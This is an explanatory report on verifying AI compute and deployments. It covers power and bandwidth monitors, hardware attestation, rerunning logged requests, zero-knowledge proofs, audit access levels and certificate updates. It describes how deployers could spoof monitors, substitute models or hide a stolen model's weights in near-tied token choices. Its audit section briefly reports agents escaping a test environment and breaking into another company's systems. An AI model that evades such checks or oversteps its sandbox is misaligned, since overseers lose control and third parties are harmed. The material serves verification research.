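- *Inference:* A group of 72 GPUs processes at most about 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. At two bytes per token, the traffic is 1.4 MB per second, or about 10⁶ bytes per second.

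Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic. Both numbers are rough, but even if an error in each narrowed the gap tenfold, training would still need 1,000 times as much.

They then tested the idea on four Nvidia A100s, split evenly between two servers. Ordinary training of small language models sent an average of 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers. Text generation sent about 10 KB per second, and image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second. A limit of 1 MB per second separated ordinary training from both kinds of generation.

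They also tested low-communication training, in which each server trains mostly by itself and the servers combine their results only occasionally. This reduced total traffic about 100-fold, from more than 10 TB to roughly 100 GB. But the data still moved in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, so the monitor detected it easily.

Detecting this kind of training is easier than preventing it. With a hard limit of 1 MB per second, the 10 TB for ordinary training of this small model would take 116 days to transfer, and the 100 GB for low-communication training would take 28 hours. Without the limit, the ordinary run would have taken about an hour and a half at the measured speeds. The limit would thus make ordinary training about 2,000 times slower, but low-communication training only about 20 times slower. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have a slowdown of about 100 times in mind.

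The limit is much more effective against large models. A single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take more than 15 days under it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count better distributed training methods among the main threats to the approach, because they could reduce the amount of data exchanged. Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict research on such methods for the same reason.

### Where to put the limit

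The calculation for DeepSeek-R1 treats 72 GPUs as one unit and counts only the text entering and leaving it. That text alone comes to 1.4 MB per second, slightly more than the limit in the test, so a real limit would have to depend on the size of the group. A bigger problem is that servers in a large deployment exchange much more than text.

The SGLang system described earlier, for example, has to send the KV cache from the servers that process prompts to the servers that generate answers. At 70 KB per token and 52,300 input tokens per second, each server that processes prompts would send about 3.7 GB per second, which is more than Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for training. They acknowledge that their test left out KV caches and other techniques common in production.

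| Work | Traffic between servers or groups of servers |
|---|---|
| Text generation, in the test | 10 KB/s |
| Image generation, in the test | up to 700 KB/s |
| **Limit in the test** | **1 MB/s** |
| DeepSeek-R1 inference, text only, 72 GPUs | 1.4 MB/s |
| Low-communication training, in the test | bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Ordinary training of small models, in the test | 2–3 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 inference, prompts and answers on separate servers | 3.7 GB/s |
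| DeepSeek-R1 training | 270 GB/s |

Spreading a model's experts over several servers creates still more traffic. If every token requires 120 transfers of 14 KB between servers, a server generating DeepSeek's 14,800 tokens per second would handle about 25 GB per second.

The solution is to put the limit around all the servers that run one copy of the model together. But a larger group can do more training without sending anything across the boundary. At 40% of peak speed, 72 H100s would take about six weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft bans further training of an existing model. Newer chips would take less time. A regulator therefore has to choose between small groups, which prevent more training, and large ones, which serve popular models more cheaply.

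The draft's definition of a cluster is looser than the limit in the test. It treats chips as one cluster if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second (about 3.1 GB per second). The training runs on the four A100s stayed below that. The draft also covers slower links if the owner uses the chips together, but inspectors would need another way to find out whether the owner does.

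Loading a model is another complication, because sending DeepSeek-R1's weights to a server at 1 MB per second would take almost eight days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts of faster transfer, or routing the weights through a server that inspectors trust, which would check them and then pass them on at full speed. The trusted server would cost more, but inspectors would also know which weights had been loaded.

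Despite these problems, the approach has practical advantages over recognising workloads. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple software version, which reveals only how much data moves, would take a few weeks of engineering to install. Scher and colleagues suggest low-bandwidth cables, which inspectors could look at directly. To train models, an owner would then have to rewire the data centre, which for a large one would take far longer than the seven hours in the earlier example.

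### What both methods leave open

Whoever owns the machines can often control the measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the owner's hardware. The same problem affects Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that protects the readings, signs them before sending and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

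Monfared and colleagues look for a test that doesn't depend on trusting the chip. Their verifier sends the GPU a computing puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else. Different puzzles occupy different parts of the chip, such as its matrix units or its memory. A late answer could reveal that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not whether it is training a model or serving one. The puzzles also use power and take up computing time that the owner would otherwise sell.

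External equipment is harder to fake but needs people on site. Gargiulo and Kulp say their probe would probably require continuous monitoring at the facility and protection against tampering. Separate network hardware could limit traffic, and the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. These demands are reasonable in a treaty between governments that distrust each other, but they would be excessive for a small cloud company under ordinary regulation.

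Reinforcement learning is a gap in what the methods measure. The draft treaty counts it as training, but much of what the chips do during it is inference. Rahman and Tajdari don't list it among the ordinary training workloads they tested, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave it to future research. A strict limit on links would hinder reinforcement learning spread over many groups of servers, but not a run that fits inside one group. Each group needs updated weights, and sending a full copy of DeepSeek-R1 over the limited links takes almost eight days. Ansari warns more generally that workload classification works only while training and inference have distinct signatures, and that those signatures may become more alike as the two converge.

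Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small number of weights, is hard to stop with a limit on links because it needs little communication and often fits on a single GPU. Both classifiers were trained on examples of it and detected it well when it was not disguised. It uses too little computation to produce a new frontier model, but it can remove safeguards from an existing one.

The draft treaty does not monitor small clusters. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find. The limit is fairly strict for training, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but it allows a lot of inference. The same 16 chips can hold DeepSeek-R1 and, at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured, run about 260 conversations at once at 45 tokens per second each.

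Finally, all these tests used Nvidia chips, so the classifiers are untested on almost 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google's TPUs and the chips made by Amazon and Huawei have their own readings and patterns of power use, and Huawei's would be especially important in an agreement with China. A limit on traffic should transfer more easily to other chips, because the need to exchange gradients comes from the training method rather than the chip.

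### Inference with which model, and for what?

Even if these problems were solved and a regulator could be sure that a data centre did only inference, the regulator wouldn't know which model was running. It might be an approved chatbot, a stolen model or one trained secretly elsewhere. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as a limit of their approach, because traffic volume can't distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. Kimpson's monitor comes closer, since it compares the chip with a specific declared workload, but Kimpson served only one model and so did not test whether the monitor can tell two similar models apart.

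The purpose of a computation is even harder to detect, because a chip can use the same power to answer a student's question as to look for security flaws in a bank's software. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. They note that many AI companies already monitor requests for signs of biological weapons work, but they consider it unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is. They expect verifying how models are used to become harder, and perhaps impossible, if models grow much more capable before a treaty takes effect.

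Scher and colleagues want the treaty to ban research on better training methods, because algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. Permitted models running in a data centre could do some of that research. The data centre would pass every test for hidden training as long as it didn't run large experiments, and the results could later make a small, unmonitored cluster more dangerous.

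Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds that verification is the main constraint in every arrangement it considers for governing inference. Power readings and traffic limits can help verify that no large training run is under way. To learn which model is running and what it is doing, inspectors need access to some of the content, such as the weights when the owner loads them or a log of requests and answers that they can rerun.

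## Can an outsider check which model is running?

An outsider can check which model is running only with the deployer's cooperation or with hardware the deployer can't tamper with. The method with the least overhead is to log every request, rerun a random sample on trusted machines and compare the answers. This works well in tests, but whoever reruns the requests needs the model's weights. A chip can also sign a statement about what it has loaded, or a cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them.

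The check matters because a regulator approves the model that was tested, but the deployer can save money by serving a different one, such as a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The deployer could also send some requests to a smaller model or use a version without the original safeguards.

The wrong model can also reach users by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Some scored only 61% to 72% on a rough measure of how similar their model's tool use was to the reference version's. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

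### Attestation by the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter, at least in principle. Attestation with one takes four steps:

1. *Register.* After testing the model, the evaluator computes a hash of its weights and records it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash.
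2. *Measure.* When the server loads the model, the protected environment hashes the weights and the software that runs them.
3. *Sign.* The chip signs these hashes with a secret key that never leaves it. It also signs a random number from the inspector, so that the deployer can't reuse an old statement.
4. *Compare.* The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the registered ones.

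A match proves that a genuine chip loaded the registered weights, since a compressed or fine-tuned copy would have a different hash, but not that a particular answer came from that chip. A deployer could keep one server running the registered model for inspections and serve customers from another, unless the protected environment also signs every answer.

The inspector has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and its protection against tampering. A customer who already relies on Nvidia can reasonably do so, but a rival government would find it much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach and notes that insecure chips may need replacing. Replacing them would probably be the largest cost, because the server only has to hash the weights when it loads them.

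Some leading AI chips already have the features needed for attestation, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues). But as of April 2025, those features did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, which is how deployers run the largest models (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would fix this. Attestation is therefore close to practical use between companies that trust the same chipmaker, but not between states that don't.

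Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks everything going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, for example by letting a model run only with approved safeguards in place. It could also encrypt the weights so that only certain other flexHEG devices could use them. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

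### Rerunning a sample of requests

A recomputation check requires less of the chip. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. A server between the model and its users logs each prompt, each answer, the version of the model and the random seed (the number from which the software generates its random choices).
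2. A separate, trusted server picks logged requests at random.
3. It runs the declared model on each one, using the same seed.
4. It scores how far the logged answer differs from the expected one, and staff investigate large differences.

The trusted server already has the full text of the answer, so instead of generating it again, it can process the prompt and answer together, as in prefill, and get the model's prediction for every position in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode, so checking an answer takes less hardware time than generating it.

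Knowing the seed allows an inspector to make a much stricter comparison. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. Many serving programs then add a random number to each score and choose the token with the highest total. An inspector with the seed can generate the same random numbers and work out which token the program should have chosen.

Karvonen and colleagues' scoring method, Token-DiFR, subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total. Suppose the inspector's totals are 8.31 for "sofa", 8.29 for "couch" and 5.10 for "rug". If the log contains "sofa", the difference is zero. If it contains "couch", the difference is 0.02, which a small rounding error could explain. If it contains "rug", the difference is 3.21, which an honest run is very unlikely to produce. The inspector averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average for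 runs known to be honest.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression within 300 output tokens. The AUC, which measures how well the scores separate two groups, was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when only the KV cache was compressed, to 8 bits.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. The deployer records a short summary of the model's internal values, and the inspector compares it with a summary from the rerun. This tests whether the approved model processed the text, but not whether it wrote the text. A deployer could write any answer, run the approved model over it and record a summary that matches the inspector's.

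The main limitation is that the inspector needs the weights, so members of the public can use these checks only on open-weight models. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the check itself or give the weights to an auditor. An inspector without the seeds can still test an open-weight model today by asking for answers at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. But a dishonest deployer could serve the right model only for requests at that setting. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test speculative decoding, in which a small helper model predicts several tokens ahead, though many large services use something like it.

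### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The resulting rounding errors are tiny, but they occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token may then change. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The recomputation check avoids most of this problem by feeding the model the logged text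 instead of generating new text, and more than 98% of tokens then match exactly.

These differences limit how small a change the inspector can detect. When the honest runs of one model included two types of GPU, the basic score could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Another honest setup with different serving software differed from the reference about as much as a compressed KV cache did, so an inspector would have to decide whether to accept that software.

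*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) finds that recording more information can remove the differences. Reruns matched the originals in every bit when the chip type, software versions, weight format, division of work between chips and batch size were the same. Only the batch size changes during normal service, so the deployer needs to log only one extra number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

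The inspector doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The program is a proof of concept and isn't built for speed. Another approach makes the result independent of batch size. An earlier attempt reduced throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version it built for V4.

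### Stealing weights through answers

Small unexplained differences can also hide a message. Suppose an attacker controls the server that runs a secret model. Whenever two tokens are almost tied, the attacker can choose one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. An accomplice who poses as an ordinary customer collects the bits and slowly rebuilds the weights.

Rinberg and colleagues designed their check to limit this theft. In their tests, about 2% of tokens had more than one acceptable choice. If each of those tokens has two, the attacker can send one bit per 50 tokens. A 1 TB model contains 8 trillion bits, so the theft would take 400 trillion tokens, or more than six years of DeepSeek's output at its February 2025 rate. This estimate is simplified, and an attacker could look for prompts that produce more such tokens.

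Their main result uses more cautious assumptions. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity usable for hidden data, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. In their example, a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, so stealing a 1 TB model takes one day without the check and more than 200 days with it. (They write "Gb", which usually means gigabits, but the figures work only in gigabytes.) They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference in how many false alarms staff would have to investigate.

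The result also depends on a log that nobody can alter, a trusted checking server, and a sample that the attacker can't predict. It assumes the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of answers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a deployer prove which model it used without giving anyone the weights. The deployer first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer an inspector selects, the deployer then computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to the prompt, give that answer. The inspector can check the proof without trusting the deployer's chips or software. An evaluator still has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model it tested, and most proof systems reveal the model's architecture.

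The problem has been how long these proofs take to produce. Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical, citing an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. That estimate appears to be about 2,000 times too high because it treats zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time for one token. *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer proof system, reports that zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. For 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, this comes to 804 seconds, so the 803 seconds, or about 13 minutes, covered the whole text.

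Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters, although part of the gain comes from a better GPU. Sable's proofs don't yet hide the model's weights. The paper also reports that another system, FlashProve, hides the weights and needs 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter on an H100.

Proving 1,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, would take about 21 seconds at FlashProve's rate. Generating them takes 1.4 seconds of an H100's time at the speed SemiAnalysis measured, and rerunning them as a prompt takes about 0.15 seconds at the speed of the SGLang system. A proof therefore takes about 15 times as long as generating the answer and well over 100 times as long as rerunning it. It may take longer still, because FlashProve's figure is for short texts and *Sable*'s proofs for a mixture-of-experts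 model took 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter.

Proving every answer still takes far too much computation, but proving a small sample now looks practical. The systems remain research prototypes, and some are at a much earlier stage. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured complete layers only at very small sizes and extrapolated to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, and reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside one is an unsolved problem, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026).

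### How many requests to check

Suppose a deployer serves 1% of requests with another model, and rerunning any of those requests would expose the substitution. Each random check then has a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of catching it is about 95%. The table shows other cases from Cankaya's system overview.

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% substitution | Chance of catching a 0.1% substitution | Share ruled out with 95% confidence if every check passes |
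|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | above 0.10% |

The number of checks doesn't depend on how many requests the service handles. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, 300 checks cover 300,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis measured a cost of 44 cents per million tokens for generating text with DeepSeek-R1 on H100s. Even at that rate, the 300 checks would cost about 13 cents. Proving the same answers at FlashProve's rate would take less than two hours on one H100.

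False alarms complicate the example. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 300 checks of an honest deployer will produce three alarms on average. The dishonest deployer in the example would produce about six. One alarm therefore proves nothing, and the inspector would need more checks or longer answers to tell the two deployers apart. Exact reruns would help because a single mismatch would mean that the log was false or that something had gone wrong.

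Random checks are also unlikely to catch rare substitutions. A deployer that gives a different model to one customer in a million will almost certainly escape 3,000 checks. To detect the substitution, that customer would have to test the answers it receives. The deployer must also commit to its log before it learns which requests the inspector has chosen. Otherwise, it could prepare those answers separately.

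### Accounting for all the chip time

A check on logged requests cannot detect work that the deployer left out of the log. Petrie and colleagues propose that each flexHEG device issue a signed receipt for every job, recording the data it used and the amount of computation. The owner could then add up the receipts. If they account for the data centre's entire capacity and none of the jobs broke a rule, there was no spare capacity for a hidden job that did. The devices could combine the receipts into a single statement, so the inspector would not have to see the details.

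Even a small gap in the accounting of chip time would allow a lot of inference. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chip time equals 1,000 chips running continuously. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek-R1, they could generate 64 billion tokens a day, more than a third of the output of DeepSeek's entire service in February 2025. If the owner used them for training, they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about a month.

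Full accounting would require:

- A complete list of chips, since receipts can't reveal a data centre that nobody knows about.
- Receipts for non-AI work, and evidence that idle or broken chips really did nothing.
- A good estimate of how long each job should take, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.
- A way to trace results between chips, so that the owner can't count work twice or bring in the results of unreported work as ordinary data.

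Job length is especially hard to estimate for inference. Decoding in small batches leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so an operator could add unreported requests to the same batch with little effect on speed. Cankaya suggests that exact reruns could expose them, because batch size affects rounding. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference to prefill for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results in decode. Reruns would therefore expose only some hidden requests.

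### Verification between rival states

Two rival governments can't simply agree to trust Nvidia or to hand over their weights. Each has to assume that the other will try to cheat and also to steal secrets during inspections. Cankaya's system overview, a working draft published for criticism, tries to meet both concerns with equipment added to existing data centres:

1. Devices copy the traffic that enters and leaves each group of a few hundred accelerators. They hash it and send only the hashes to the inspecting state.
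2. The data centre's owner keeps the original traffic, along with a record of what each part contains.
3. The inspecting state picks hashes at random, and the owner enters the matching data into an isolated audit room inside the data centre.
4. At least three sets of computers, trusted by the owner, the inspecting state and a third party, each check the data against the hashes and rerun the request.
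5. If all the computers agree, a short result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

Inspectors would also guard the site and look for hidden cables or radio signals. KV caches and other heavy traffic would stay inside each group of chips, so the devices would have much less data to copy. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the chips it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Several parts of the design don't exist yet.

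The design relies on deterrence, since inspectors need to catch a cheating government only once to expose it. Readers who commented on the draft objected that this works only if an alarm clearly means cheating. Exact reruns could come close to meeting that condition when inspectors are checking which model ran. But Cankaya also wants AI systems to judge whether a model's use was forbidden, and these would often be wrong, so real cheating could be mistaken for a false alarm. Readers also pointed out that the design can't find secret data centres, which Cankaya accepts and leaves to other methods.

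Harack and colleagues suggest building a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and neither controls. The chips or added network equipment would produce commitments to the data each side used, and the neutral centre would later check the data itself. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Adding new features to AI chips would take several years, whereas separate devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy.

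Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious, judging that states could probably get around both chip features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If governments reached an agreement next year, they would probably have to start with these methods and add technical checks later.

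### Why identical weights are not enough

All these methods can show that the deployer ran the declared model, but not that the model is safe. A model that helps people make weapons still has a valid hash. The check is useful because it connects the running model to earlier tests, so its usefulness depends on the quality of those tests.

The same weights can also behave very differently in different services. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) lists what can change an answer without changing the weights, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents, changes to the model's internal values and adjustments to token scores. For example, if a model is equally likely to recommend either of two brands, software that adds 1.39 to the first brand's score raises the probability of recommending it from 50% to 80%, while the hash of the weights stays the same.

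Camargo proves that an inspector can't tell from the answers alone where such a preference comes from. Any pattern of answers the model could produce could come from some adjustment of its scores or from a different model with no adjustment. So an inspector needs to see inside the system or have a trusted reference to compare it with. Activation-DiFR would miss the adjustment because it compares internal values from before the software changes the scores. Token-DiFR should detect the adjustment if the registered settings don't include it. If they do, the rerun will match, and someone has to decide whether the setting is acceptable.

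The registered description should therefore cover the whole system that answers users:

- the weights and the format in which the server stores them
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the deployer adds to each conversation
- the sources from which the system retrieves documents
- any changes to the model's internal values or token scores
- the sampling settings, such as temperature
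- the filters on requests and answers
- the tools the model can use, and what it may do with them
- the software that runs it all

Camargo suggests registering hashes of such components, which would let an auditor detect a change without making the contents public. A hash is not enough for tools, because a web search can return different pages a day later. To rerun an agent's work, the auditor needs a log of everything the tools returned. Each update to a prompt or filter also creates a new version of the system, even if the weights stay the same. A deployer that changes its prompt every week would need a signed record of the changes and a rule about which ones require new tests.

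## What can certification or audit of a deployed model cover?

An outside auditor can examine a model's weights, the system built around them, a specific use of that system, or the practices of the company that runs it. A certificate is a formal finding that one of these meets a standard, and it is weak evidence about the other three.

A single model's results can vary greatly with the test setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test made of game-like environments whose rules a model has to work out for itself, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes both results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. A certificate that gave only one score would mislead either a customer who plans to use something like the standard setup, and so needs the lower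 score, or a regulator who wants to know what the model can do when used skilfully, and so needs the higher one.

### Four things to examine

Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An auditor could examine:

- *The weights.* The auditor tests V4-Flash without filters, for example to see whether it can write working attack code. The finding is useful to everyone who runs the same file, but only up to the inference budget in the tests.
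- *The system.* This adds the prompt, filters, tools and inference budget that the company has chosen. The finding applies to this product and not to other products built on V4-Flash.
- *One use.* The same system might screen job applicants and draft emails. Screening calls for evidence about bias and about who makes the final decision, while drafting emails may need no outside audit at all.
- *The company.* The auditor checks who can approve a release, how staff respond to incidents, how well the company protects its weights and which other models it runs.

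In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer or a model family in general. The assessment record they propose would list the version, permitted and excluded uses, users, connected tools and data, and everything the auditor left out.

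Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer audits that start from the company, because a narrow audit can be correct and still mislead. A laboratory runs many models at once, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. The live system may have different filters from the tested one. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry them out in small steps as an agent. A well-protected API helps little if thieves can copy the weights from a research server.

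These positions are more compatible than they first appear. A hospital choosing a product needs a finding about that product in its own setting, while a government worried about catastrophic misuse needs to know about the laboratory's security and unreleased models. Neither kind of finding should be accepted as a substitute for the other.

### What different kinds of access can establish

An auditor with query access can send prompts and read the answers, and with enough queries can measure how often a system does something. Suppose a recruitment tool approves 60% of one group and 45% of another. With 100 test applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the estimate is very rough. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 4,900 applicants from each group. An auditor who could also see the model's internal values would still need a representative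 sample.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit to find out when deeper access helps. They used a small neural network as the auditor and varied its size, the number of queries it could make and how many of the audited model's layers it could see.

- *Bias.* The auditor estimated the gap between two groups in the predictions of small classifiers. More queries and a larger auditor network helped more than access to the internals.
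- *Faked answers.* The auditor had to detect when a developer reported the model's response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive.
- *Lies.* The auditor judged whether replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit, and more queries and a larger network helped modestly.

The first two results come from small classifiers, so they may not hold for a frontier model. But they suggest that a regulator should decide what the audit is for before deciding what access to demand. If a company refuses to reveal its model's internals, an auditor may be able to compensate with more queries in a bias audit, but probably not in an audit meant to catch the company cheating.

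Access to weights also lets an auditor remove the safeguards and measure what the model could do if they failed. It can reveal goals that are not apparent from the model's answers alone. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another had only API access. The first team found the objective that the organisers had hidden in the model, and the second did not.

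An auditor can use logs and interviews to check whether the company ran the safety tests it reported, whether it left out bad results, and whether staff followed the release procedure. Records of computing use can point to models that nobody mentioned. The auditor also needs to confirm that the audited model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures for this, though the recomputation checks described earlier would be stricter.

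They combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
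| AAL-2, months | Some internals, sample logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, several years | All models and their weights; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the chip supply | Several million dollars a year |
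| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden inference jobs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing practice had reached. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

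The cost of an audit is a minor obstacle for a leading laboratory. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal about 0.024% of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. The same audit would be a serious expense for a start-up selling one recruitment tool.

Confidentiality is harder to solve. Auditors with deep access could leak trade secrets or the model's weights. One remedy is an environment where the auditor can test the model but not copy it, and where the company can't see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this using H100s and software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production.

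An outside examiner may get little access. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Working on site brought them closer to staff and records, but unlike an AAL-1 auditor, they couldn't query the main model involved.

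In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories with access similar to an employee's, which could make audits much deeper. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already put the evaluators' independence in doubt.

### When a certificate goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, while an AAL-2 audit takes months. Unless the auditor keeps checking for changes, the report may be out of date by the time it appears.

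Repeating the entire audit after every change would be wasteful. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes a register that links each piece of evidence to the exact configuration that produced it. Each entry lists the components the evidence depends on, the changes that would invalidate it, and a review date. The owner might only record a change, ask a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, or repeat the test, depending on the size of the change and the part it affects.

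Applied to the recruitment tool, a reasonable set of triggers would be:

| Change | Fresh assessment |
|---|---|
| New version of the weights | Repeat the tests of abilities, safeguards and bias |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat the same tests, including on subjects the fine-tuning was not meant to affect |
| New tool or wider permissions | Test what the whole system can do with it; earlier tests of the weights still stand |
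| Larger inference budget | Repeat the tests of dangerous abilities at the new maximum |
| New prompt or filter | Repeat a sample of the safeguard and bias tests, and all of them if the sample changes much |
| New use or group of users | Assess the new use; reuse technical evidence only where conditions match |
| Serious incident | Review the control that failed and everything that relied on it |

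An average score can hide the side effects of fine-tuning. Suppose a company updates a model to answer medical questions, then tests it on 1,000 legal questions. If 50 answers change from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, the accuracy stays the same, even though a tenth of the answers have switched between right and wrong. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) reports this kind of hidden change in medical and legal updates to its two main models and in ten publicly available fine-tuned models.

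Its remedy is to declare in advance where an update may change the model's decisions, and then measure how often decisions change elsewhere. If no decisions change on 300 randomly chosen questions from outside the declared area, the rate of change there is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as in the random checks described earlier. This shows where the update changed decisions but not whether the changes were good, so the company still has to test the medical answers themselves.

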